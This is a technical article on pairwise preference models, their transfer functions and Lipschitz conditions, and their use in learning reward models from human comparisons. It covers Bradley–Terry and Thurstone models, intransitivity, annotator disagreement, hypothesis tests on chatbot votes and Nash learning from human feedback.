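# Pairwise preference models with Lipschitz transfer functions: learning utilities and rewards from human comparisons

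## Comparisons, hidden utilities and the transfer function

A pairwise preference model is a statistical model of how people choose between two options. The data record only which option was picked in each comparison. The model assigns each option a number, called its latent utility, which nobody observes directly. The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. Statisticians have fitted such models to taste tests, chess results and journal citations, and AI developers use them to build reward models, the trained functions that score an AI system's outputs.

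### Why ask people to compare

If people compared two things by silently scoring both and subtracting, scores would always carry at least as much information as comparisons. A person who rates an image from 0 to 100 has about a hundred possible answers, and two ratings show which image scored higher, but the ratings can't be recovered from a comparison.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, and the tasks included estimating the ages of people in photographs, the distances between cities and the share of a box that a circle fills. Participants were randomly assigned either to type in numbers or to pick the larger of two. The researchers then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the errors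 in both groups. For city distances, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted numbers 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Advertising taglines have no true answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between participants instead, and the rates were nearly equal (29% and 31%).

Comparing items produced fewer errors and took less time than scoring them in all seven tasks, though some of the time saved may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two. The lower error rate is the more telling result, because it means that people do not compare items by scoring them first. Comparisons still aren't necessarily better data, because each yields at most one bit and must be much less noisy than a score to make up for that. The paper's advice is to try both methods on a few items whose true values are known.

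Other reasons to prefer comparisons vary by field. Some judges are more generous than others, and the same judge may drift over an afternoon; a comparison cancels any generosity that applies equally to both options. In food tasting, Bradley (1982) notes in *Paired Comparisons*, the senses tire, so it helps to give a person few samples at once. For search engines, Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, point out that no one knows how to turn a user's clicks into an absolute score for a page of results, such as 5.6. But if a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list, the clicks show fairly reliably which method the user preferred. For language models, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, stress that people can recognise acceptable behaviour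 much more easily than they can define it.

### The model and its conditions

Write u(x) for the latent utility of option x. The model is

P(x preferred to y) = ρ(u(x) − u(y)).

The utility gap z is the difference u(x) − u(y). The transfer function ρ turns this gap into a probability. Many papers call ρ the link function and write it as σ or F.

The probability on the left can be the share of occasions on which one person, asked repeatedly, would pick x, or the share of people in a population who would pick x if asked once. Yue and Joachims use the second reading for search users, and Halpern and colleagues use it for annotators of AI outputs. The formula is the same under both readings, but under the first, a probability of 0.6 means that the person's choice varies, while under the second it may reflect disagreement between people whose own choices are stable.

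Authors usually place three conditions on ρ. For example, *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) states all three, the first in a stronger form.

The transfer function ρ is increasing, so a larger advantage in utility means a higher chance of winning. It also satisfies ρ(0) = 1/2, so a judge is equally likely to choose either of two equally good options. Finally, ρ(−z) = 1 − ρ(z), so if x beats y with probability 0.7, then y beats x with probability 0.3, regardless of which is named first. This last condition excludes judges who favour whichever option is on the left, and it assumes that judges must choose one option and cannot declare a tie. It also implies the second condition, since setting z = 0 gives ρ(0) = 1 − ρ(0).

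These conditions leave a great many curves in play. Three of them account for most of the literature.

### Logistic, probit and linear

The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic transfer function, ρ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Thurstone model, also called the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the probit transfer function, ρ(z) = Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. The linear transfer function is ρ(z) = (1 + z)/2, for gaps z between −1 and 1.

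If three options, A, B and C, have utilities 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the gaps are 0.4 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 1.0 between A and C.

| Transfer function | A over B (z = 0.4) | B over C (z = 0.6) | A over C (z = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Probit | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the linear row, the better option wins every time at a gap of 1. At a gap of 1.2 the formula would return 1.1, which is not a probability, so anyone who uses the linear function has to keep the utilities within a range of length one. The logistic and probit curves never reach 0 or 1, however far apart the options are, and they flatten out as the gap grows.

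With a logistic transfer function, we can give each option x a positive number π(x) = e^(u(x)), which Bradley calls its "worth". The probability that x beats y is then π(x)/(π(x) + π(y)), so the odds are π(x) to π(y).

Bradley's chapter illustrates the benefit of tying all the pairs to a single list of utilities. It uses an older taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 judgements in total, in which nobody compared the third version with the fourth. Without a model, the test gives no estimate for that pair. The fitted worths are about 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the predicted probability that a taster prefers the third version to the fourth is 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62. The model has only three free parameters for the six pair probabilities, so comparisons of the other pairs provide information about this one.

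### Deriving the transfer function from noise

We can derive ρ, which has looked arbitrary so far, in an older and more natural way by starting with a person whose impressions fluctuate.

Suppose that on looking at x a person registers not u(x) itself but u(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a random error, and that the same holds for y. The person picks whichever impression is stronger. Then x wins exactly when

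u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y),

which rearranges to ε(y) − ε(x) < u(x) − u(y). The probability of this event is the probability that the difference between the two errors falls below z. Viewed as a function of z, that is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, and this function is ρ. The conditions listed earlier now come almost for free. A cumulative distribution function never decreases. And if the two errors are independent, continuous and share one distribution, then their difference is symmetric around zero, which gives ρ(−z) = 1 − ρ(z). Economists call models of this family random utility models; Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describes their different members as different assumptions about the distribution of the noise.

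If the errors are normal, each with standard deviation s, their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2, so x wins with probability Φ(z/(s√2)). When utility is measured in units of s√2, this is the probit function.

The logistic function comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. Under Gumbel noise the chance that the impression of x stays below a level t is exp(−π(x)e^(−t)), with π(x) = e^(u(x)) as before. To find the probability that x wins, take each level t, multiply the density of x's impression at t by the chance that y's impression lies below t, and add up over all levels:

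P(x preferred to y) = ∫ π(x)e^(−t) exp(−π(x)e^(−t)) · exp(−π(y)e^(−t)) dt.

The two exponentials multiply to give exp(−(π(x) + π(y))e^(−t)). If we factor out π(x)/(π(x) + π(y)), the remaining integrand is the density of another Gumbel variable, which integrates to 1. The original integral therefore equals π(x)/(π(x) + π(y)), and dividing top and bottom by π(x) gives 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) relates a 1967 argument for why people's impressions might carry Gumbel noise. Thompson and Singh, who made the argument, supposed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of these stimuli, it is roughly normal, and the probit model follows. If it is the strongest of them, it is roughly Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, and the logistic model follows.

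Pairwise data cannot confirm that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that some other, unusual noise distributions also have logistic differences and so give the same pair probabilities. Only the Gumbel distribution fits once people also choose from sets of three. A good fit of the Bradley–Terry model to pairs is therefore evidence about the difference of the errors, not about the errors themselves.

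The linear function fits this picture less well. It requires the difference between the two errors to be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, which is impossible if the errors are independent and share a distribution. (The characteristic function of such a difference, a transform that encodes its distribution, is never negative, but that of the uniform distribution is negative in places.) One can still attach the noise to the comparison as a whole instead of to the two impressions, but people mostly choose the linear form because it makes the algebra easy.

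### What the data leave open

Adding 5 to every utility in the example gives A, B and C utilities of 6.0, 5.6 and 5.0. The gaps between them stay the same, and so do the probabilities, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two lists. The zero of utility is therefore a convention. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, make the utilities sum to zero, while Bradley makes the worths sum to one, and either choice works. Comparisons alone can show that A is better than B, but not that A is good. If the options fall into two groups and nobody has compared a member of one with a member of the other, each group has its own free constant, and the two groups can't be ranked against each other without a further assumption that links them.

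The unit is also arbitrary, as long as ρ is rescaled to match. If we multiply the utilities by ten, to get 10, 6 and 0, and replace ρ(z) by ρ(z/10), every probability stays the same. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues write the model as F(z/σ), where σ is a noise scale that they take as known, so multiplying the utilities and σ by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged. The unit is therefore definite only once we choose a particular ρ, including its noise scale. With the logistic function as written above, a utility difference of one unit gives odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1. With the probit function, one unit is one standard deviation of the noise difference.

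This is why one should not read too much into the differences between the rows of the table. If 73% of people prefer one option to another, the gap is 1.0 on the logistic function, 0.61 on the probit and 0.46 on the linear, much as one distance has different numbers in miles and kilometres. The curves also differ in shape, however, so no constant factor converts one scale exactly into another. If the logistic probabilities for A over B and for B over C are treated as data and converted into probit gaps, the gaps are 0.250 and 0.374. Their sum implies that A beats C with probability 0.734, where the logistic model has 0.731. It would take more than 30,000 comparisons of A with C to bring the standard error of the observed frequency down to the size of that discrepancy. The same calculation with the linear function gives 0.744, a larger discrepancy.

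Hamilton and colleagues likewise report that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar, and Bradley found the same in applications. The choice between the two is therefore largely a matter of convenience when utility gaps are moderate. It can matter more for very large gaps, where both curves are nearly flat.

### From Thurstone to the Lipschitz condition

The noisy-utility idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He noted that an observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that the impression itself fluctuates. He used the amount of fluctuation as his unit. In Case V, the simplest of his five cases, all specimens fluctuate equally, and the distance between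 two of them is √2 times the normal deviate of the observed proportion. The factor is √2 because his unit is the spread of one impression, not of the difference between two. If 84% of judgements favour one specimen, the deviate is about 1 and the distance about 1.41. Thurstone acknowledged that the normal curve was a choice and suggested that other shapes might be tried, but he kept it because it agreed closely with the data he had.

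Several people discovered the logistic version. Ernst Zermelo proposed it for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is named, discovered it independently in 1952, in work that included a small tasting of roast pork from pigs on different diets. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it without assuming any noise. His Choice Axiom requires, roughly, that the relative chances of choosing two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. If people are twice as likely to choose tea as milk when coffee is available, they must also be twice as likely to do so when it isn't. The axiom implies that every option has a positive worth and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its worth. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Luce published a table showing that his predictions for pairs were almost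 identical to Thurstone's.

All of these authors estimated a separate number for each option on a list. Yue and Joachims instead worked with search-ranking methods whose parameters could be adjusted continuously (367 parameters in one simulation), so there were infinitely many candidates and most would never be compared. They named the task the dueling bandits problem. A learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and tries to avoid showing users bad ones while it learns. The learner can't make progress unless nearby options perform similarly, so Yue and Joachims assumed that both the utility and the transfer function are Lipschitz.

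A Lipschitz function is one whose steepness has a ceiling. For the transfer function the condition reads

|ρ(a) − ρ(b)| ≤ Γ|a − b| for all gaps a and b,

where Γ is a fixed number, the Lipschitz constant or upper slope bound. As a picture, draw the graph of ρ, choose any point on it, and rule two straight lines through that point, one climbing with slope Γ and one falling with slope Γ. To the left and right of the point the lines enclose two wedges, like a bow tie. The function is Lipschitz with constant Γ if the graph never leaves the bow tie, wherever on the curve one centres it.

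All three standard transfer functions satisfy this condition. Someone who always picks the better option, however small the difference, violates it, because their ρ jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero and no finite Γ can bound the slope there. In the noise model, the slope of ρ at z is the density of the noise difference at z, so the smallest possible Γ is the peak height of that density. Noisier choosers have gentler curves. Γ also depends on the unit of utility, so multiplying all utilities by ten, as above, divides Γ by ten.

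Sharma and colleagues add a floor to the ceiling. They require two positive constants, λ and Γ, such that for any two gaps z₁ ≥ z₂ in the range that can occur,

λ(z₁ − z₂) ≤ ρ(z₁) − ρ(z₂) ≤ Γ(z₁ − z₂).

A function that satisfies both inequalities is bi-Lipschitz. The right-hand inequality prevents a small change in utility from causing a large change in how people choose. The left-hand inequality, with its lower slope bound λ, ensures that a real change in utility has a noticeable effect on their choices.

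## When choices can be explained by utility differences

Both slope bounds assume that utilities exist for ρ to act on. Data can violate this assumption, because some patterns of choice are impossible under any utilities and any transfer function.

### What the model rules out

Write P(A, B) for the probability that A beats B. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Both utility gaps are then zero or more, and the gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. Since ρ is increasing,

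P(A, C) ≥ the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, note that the Bradley–Terry model, the Thurstone model and many of their extensions impose it.

The most obvious violation is a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. But the property can also fail without a cycle. Suppose 98% of readers prefer an essay with one spelling mistake corrected to the uncorrected version, and readers split evenly between the uncorrected version and a different essay. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the corrected version to beat the different essay at least 98% of the time, but correcting one word would more plausibly move the figure from 50% to 51%. The errors in a reader's impressions of two nearly identical essays cancel, whereas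 the usual derivation of ρ assumes that the errors are independent.

The economist Gerard Debreu gave a more demanding condition in 1958, which concerns four options at a time. It is known as the quadruple condition:

P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D).

Utility differences imply this condition. Suppose that A's utility lead over B is at least as large as C's lead over D. Adding B's utility minus C's to both sides shows that A's lead over C is at least as large as B's lead over D. Now suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, C beats D 60%, B beats C 60%, A beats C 75%, B beats D 80% and A beats D 85%. Every set of three satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but A beats B more often than C beats D, while A beats C less often than B beats D. No utilities can produce these percentages, whatever the transfer function.

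Debreu proved that his condition is also sufficient if there are enough options for every intermediate probability to occur. It isn't sufficient for a short list, so one has to check directly whether any utilities put the utility differences in the same order as the probabilities, by solving a system of linear inequalities.

The Bradley–Terry model is much stricter, because it fixes the curve as well. Its utility gap equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so log-odds must add along a chain:

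log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 for each pair. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply to 49 to 9, so A must beat C about 84% of the time. If the transfer function can be chosen freely, A could beat C at any rate above 70%. Choice rates among three options can therefore easily rule out Bradley–Terry, but they rule out the general model only if they violate transitivity, which here means that A beats C 70% of the time or less.

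### Drawing winners and losers independently

A preference dataset for language models usually records a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution of such records and ask when the Bradley–Terry model can represent it. For a fixed prompt, it can do so if and only if there is a positive function h with

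P(y wins and y′ loses) / P(y′ wins and y loses) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair of responses that the data contain. The left side is the odds that y beats y′. The condition requires these odds to split into a number that belongs to y alone and a number that belongs to y′ alone. The function h is what Bradley called the worth, and its logarithm is the reward.

One way of building a dataset guarantees this. Draw the winner from one distribution, p₊, and the loser from another, p₋, independently of each other. The odds become

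p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′)p₋(y)),

which splits as required, with h(y) = p₊(y)/p₋(y). The reward is the logarithm of that ratio. Developers can arrange this on purpose by generating good and bad answers with two separate systems. The resulting reward then measures how much more often a response comes from the good source than from the bad one, and it exists even if no judge with utilities was ever involved.

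Conversely, if Bradley–Terry holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but it need not be the dataset at hand. Pukdee and colleagues therefore treat strong dependence between winners and losers as a warning sign. Such dependence arises, for example, when someone produces the winning response by editing the losing one, as with the corrected essay above.

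When the condition fails, the fitted model still converges, with unlimited data, to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences. The usual training loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the predicted preference probabilities approximate the true ones. Because this average is taken over the pairs shown, closeness depends on how often people compare each pair, and an error on a rarely compared pair adds little to the loss.

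The same paper checked this on synthetic data with 16 items, by distorting a Bradley–Terry model in a way that left its closest Bradley–Terry approximation unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target with and without the distortion. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the undistorted data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the distorted data, where part of the error comes from the model and can't be removed by more comparisons.

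### Pooling people who disagree

Even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, their pooled choices generally don't. Suppose that half of the annotators have utilities 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The first group prefers A to B 88% of the time (the logistic function at 2) and the second 50%, so the pooled rate is 69%. The pooled rate for B over C is also 69%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of these two preferences add, so A should beat C 83% of the time. The actual pooled rate is 74%, the average of 98% in the first group and 50% in the second.

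What a fitted Bradley–Terry model would predict depends on which pairs the annotators see.

| | A over B, and B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| True pooled preferences | 69% | 74% |
| Fit if A and C almost never meet | 69% | 83% |
| Fit if all pairs are equally common | 65% | 78% |
| Fit if A and C meet almost every time | 63% | 74% |

The probit and linear functions do no better here: given the two figures of 69%, they predict 84% and 88% for A over C. Yet a scalar utility does exist. Keep the utilities 4, 2 and 0 and use

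ρ(z) = 1/4 + σ(z)/2,

where σ is the logistic function. This curve is increasing and symmetric, it reproduces all three pooled figures, and it levels off at 75% because half of the annotators never stop guessing. The same trick works whenever annotators share one list of utilities and differ only in how strongly they respond to it, since averaging their curves gives another transfer function. In that case the error lies in the assumed curve, a problem that arises even when a scalar utility exists.

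Disagreement about the order of the options is harder to accommodate. Suppose that three equal groups always choose according to these rankings:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three groups put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so each majority is 67%. This cycle is an example of the Condorcet paradox. A utility model would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible, so no transfer function can fit these majorities.

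A Bradley–Terry fit will still return scores. If all three pairs are equally common, it gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If A and C are almost never compared, it ranks A above B above C and predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Leaving out a different pair would put a different response on top, so the ranking reflects the choice of pairs rather than anything the annotators have in common.

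Halpern and colleagues describe what pooled fitting does when data are unlimited, each response has its own free score, and the two members of each pair are drawn independently from one distribution. At the best fit, slightly changing a response's score no longer improves the loss, which happens exactly when the response's average predicted win rate against a random rival equals its average actual win rate. The actual rate is called the Borda score, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Since the predicted rate rises with the fitted score, the fit ranks responses by Borda score, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. This result doesn't hold for every fitting method. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) studied spectral methods, which estimate the worths from a Markov chain, and proved that with n options, a departure from the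 model of order 1/√n is enough to make the spectral ranking differ from the Borda ranking.

Ranking by Borda score favours a response that most people find acceptable against most rivals. This can be a sensible compromise, but critics object that it rewards blandness over answers that some people love and others dislike. The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the pool. In the cycle above, all three Borda scores are equal. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another rival that it usually beats and A another that it usually loses to. The scores, averaged over the other three responses, become 56% for B, 50% for C and 44% for A, so B now wins even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language models readily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-copies as a practical weakness of reward learning.

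Some developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted utilities then rank responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins. This discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

### Tests on real comparisons

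A wrong model with many parameters can fit the data closely, so a close fit doesn't show that one number per option is enough to explain the choices. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) built a test for any model of the form ρ(u(x) − u(y)) with a given ρ. They split the comparisons of each pair in two, estimate the utilities from one half, and use the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true win probabilities and the predicted ones. They then simulate datasets that obey the model and use the 95th percentile of the same statistic as the threshold. If the model is true, the statistic should exceed this threshold about 5% of the time.

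The paper applies the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models. The analysis started with the five models that appeared most often and added two at a time up to 21, with at most 200 votes per pair and many repetitions of the random split. About 10% of the test values exceeded the threshold for small groups, compared with about 60% for 21 models. The logistic and probit functions gave similar results, so switching between these two standard curves would not fix the poor fit. The paper suggests that groups of about nine models are small enough to place on a single scale.

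That advice may be a little generous. The smallest typical error that the test can detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), for n options and k comparisons of each pair. At equal k, a test on 21 chatbots can detect errors about half as large as a test on five. Part of the rise from 10% to 60% may therefore reflect a more sensitive test rather than a worse model. The researchers also recorded which answer came first. A bias toward the first answer would count against the model even if every chatbot had a scalar utility.

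The same test was applied to basketball games, using the 12 teams that had played most since 2002. It accepted both models over a few recent seasons and increasingly rejected them as older seasons were added. The likely reason is that teams change, so no single number describes a team's strength over two decades.

A failed fit does not prove that preferences contain cycles. Tests that look for cycles directly have mostly studied AI judges, which are language models that compare other models' outputs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in all four of its scenarios with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and generally more when the compared models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent throughout. Both judges are old models now, but *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) still describes language models' pairwise preferences as frequently intransitive.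 *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that cycles may arise because the difference between responses is too small for the judge to notice, or because the responses have different strengths, such as rigour and vividness, that the judge weighs differently from one pair to the next.

These explanations have different consequences for the utility model. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and answers once about each pair of three equally good responses, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The model therefore predicts that a noisy judge will produce more cycles as the quality gap narrows. Cycles are evidence against the model only if the judge's choice probabilities themselves form a cycle, which takes repeated questions to establish, or if the judge answers the same way every time. Conflicting criteria could produce such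 stable cycles.

Measured cycle rates for human annotators are harder to find because preference datasets are sparse, and a rate requires many judgements of all three pairs in each triple. The LMSYS votes come from people, so they show that human choices can fit a single utility scale poorly, but not that those choices form cycles. For human competitors, Lee and Chen report that more than 70% of triples violate stochastic transitivity in their best predictive model of professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II. These are triples in which a player has at least as good a chance against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker. Unlike responses to a prompt, however, players choose strategies to exploit particular opponents.

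Some results sound stronger than they are because they report only whether at least one majority cycle exists. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found one in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It used performance measures as voters, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and searched every set of three out of six measures. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how rankings arise, the probability of at least one majority cycle with three or more annotators approaches 1 exponentially fast as responses are added. For example, if three annotators rank responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of their rankings of any given triple produce a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty responses contain ten separate triples, which alone give a 44% chance of at least one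 cycle. With 150 responses the chance is at least 94%, although most triples are still transitive.

### One score or a model of the preferences

Those who use a scalar utility model can accept nearly all of this. The model needs one number per option instead of one per pair, and it always yields a ranking. It also provides the score that the standard way of training a language model on human feedback maximises. They regard the fitted reward as the best available summary of the comparisons and tolerate small departures from the model. Pukdee and colleagues' projection result gives "best" a precise meaning, but it also shows that what is best depends on which pairs people were asked about.

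The alternative is to model the preference probabilities directly, with a function of both options at once. Such general preference models need only satisfy P(x, y) = 1 − P(y, x). Without further structure, though, they can't predict a pair that nobody has compared. Lee and Chen discuss a family that adds some. In its simplest version, each option i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds that i beats j are

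aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

If every b equals 1, this reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, the Bradley–Terry model. If a and b are instead the coordinates of three options spaced equally around a circle, each option beats the next by the same margin, and the model reproduces the cycle. Lee and Chen's own method allows more numbers per option and limits the complexity of the whole table of log-odds. They prove that, under their assumptions, no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The method predicted better than Bradley–Terry on intransitive data and also performed well on largely transitive data.

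If a model permits cycles, there may be no best response. Nash learning from human feedback therefore trains a language model to produce a distribution over responses instead of a single winner. The method uses a game in which two players each choose a response, and the player whose response annotators prefer wins. The language model is trained to play an equilibrium strategy, which wins at least half the time on average against any other permitted strategy. For the three-group cycle, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. If one response beats every other and strategies are unrestricted, the equilibrium is to give that response every time.

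Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two approaches by users' average utility. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring response x to response y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β corresponds to the utility range B when utilities are measured in logistic units. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

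Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that β = 5, that 20% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for every other response, and that the other 80% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. The first group almost always chooses A, and the second group chooses A about 38% of the time. Together they choose A in almost exactly half of all comparisons, and every other pair is also a tie. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other response. The comparisons don't reflect this difference because the logistic curve flattens, so a preference ten times as strong moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half. If each user makes one comparison, no method can identify A as the response with the highest average utility, however many users there are.

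In the worst case, the factor lost in this way is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope over the whole range:

(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, and for large β it is close to β/2. Nash learning never does worse than this. By construction, it wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. Bounding the logistic curve by straight lines converts that win rate into a bound on the ratio of average utilities. Fitting a pooled reward and maximising it has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most of order β².

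The gap widens when training must keep the language model close to its original behaviour, as it normally does. The worst-case distortion of reward fitting then grows exponentially in β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, annotators mostly see responses A and B compared with a popular third response, C, so the fitted scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each is preferred to C. A small minority that loves B can lift its score above A's, even though A has a far higher average utility. The original model almost never produces C, and it must stay close to that behaviour, so training can only favour A or B, and it favours B.

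These are worst cases, and the ratios depend on where zero is set, which is only a convention. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with β = 5 would cut A's advantage from a factor of 2.5 to 1.1. We also can't tell from comparisons whether one user's utility of 1 is worth as much as another's. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the language model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward fitting can perform when the two match.

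## How an upper slope bound lets one comparison inform others

Even when a scalar utility explains people's choices, a learner with very many options needs some assumption that lets it use information about one option to learn about others. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) notes that, for learners that receive numerical payoffs, no algorithm does well on every problem with a large set of options and unrestricted payoffs. The upper slope bound Γ is one of the two parts of the usual assumption.

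### The values of Γ

The Lipschitz constant Γ is the smallest number for which |ρ(a) − ρ(b)| ≤ Γ|a − b| for all a and b. If ρ is differentiable, then by the mean value theorem ρ(a) − ρ(b) equals (a − b) times the slope of ρ at some point between a and b, so Γ is the steepest slope of the curve.

- The logistic function has slope ρ(z)(1 − ρ(z)). A number times its complement is largest when both are one half, so Γ = 1/4.
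- The probit function has the normal density as its slope, e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), which peaks at zero. So Γ = 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.
- The linear function (1 + z)/2 has slope 1/2 everywhere, so Γ = 1/2.

Sharma and colleagues derive these values and also try two less common curves. The arctangent function, 1/2 + arctan(z)/π, has Γ = 1/π, or about 0.32. The hyperbolic tangent function, (1 + tanh z)/2, has Γ = 1/2. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), which is the logistic function with a unit of utility twice as large. The larger unit doubles Γ, so one can't infer how noisy people are from Γ alone.

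A known Γ lets us convert a bound on errors in utility into a bound on errors in probability. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the logistic value, Γ = 1/4, to bound how far a reward model's predicted preferences can differ from the true ones. If the model's scores are typically off by 0.4, the difference between two scores is typically off by √2 × 0.4, or 0.57, and the predicted probability by at most a quarter of that, or 0.14. The factor √2 applies when the errors on the two responses are uncorrelated. If the model tends to overrate one response when it underrates the other, the factor can reach 2, which raises the bound to 0.20.

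### Smooth choices and smooth utilities

Γ limits how strongly utility affects choice, but not how quickly utility changes from one option to the next. That takes a distance d between options and a separate assumption about u:

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′).

It is easy to run the two conditions together, since both go by the name "Lipschitz". Yue and Joachims keep a constant for each and then multiply them. To see why the constants multiply, compare two options x and x′ with the same reference option y. The utility of y cancels from the difference between the two gaps, so

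|P(x, y) − P(x′, y)| ≤ Γ|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ ΓL·d(x, x′).

The product ΓL is the fastest rate at which the chance of beating y can change between options. Rescaling utility does not change this product, because it multiplies L and divides Γ by the same factor. Sharma and colleagues can therefore set L = 1 without loss of generality, as long as they let Γ take any value. When they test a problem with a larger utility scale, they replace Γ with LΓ throughout their method.

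However, choosing both L = 1 and the logistic function limits how strong a preference the model can represent. If no two options are more than a distance of 1 apart, no utility gap exceeds 1, so the best option beats the worst at most 73% of the time. A rate of 95% requires a gap of 2.94, so L must be at least 2.94.

The assumption about ρ is usually easier to believe, because any noise with a bounded density gives a finite Γ. Whether the assumption about u is plausible depends on how distance is measured. Inserting "not" into an instruction changes four characters and may reverse its meaning, so L would have to be large if distance counts changed characters. A distance between learned numerical representations of the texts might allow a smaller L, though that L is hard to know in advance.

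### Estimating a region from a sample

Sharma and colleagues estimate P(x, y) for every option x in a region at once, including options that nobody compares. The region has width w, meaning no two of its options are more than w apart, and the reference option y is chosen before sampling starts.

They draw n options uniformly at random from the region and compare each of them once with y. Write p̂ for the share of comparisons that the sampled options win, and p̄ for the average of P(x, y) over the whole region. For any x in the region,

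|p̂ − P(x, y)| ≤ |p̂ − p̄| + |p̄ − P(x, y)|.

The term |p̂ − p̄| is the sampling error. Each comparison is a win or a loss with average p̄, and the comparisons are independent. For such averages Hoeffding's inequality gives

probability that |p̂ − p̄| ≥ ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure one will accept, and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

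The term |p̄ − P(x, y)| is the bias from treating x as an average member of its region. Every option in the region has a win probability within ΓLw of x's, so the average is also within ΓLw, which bounds the bias. Reducing the bias requires narrowing the region rather than collecting more comparisons.

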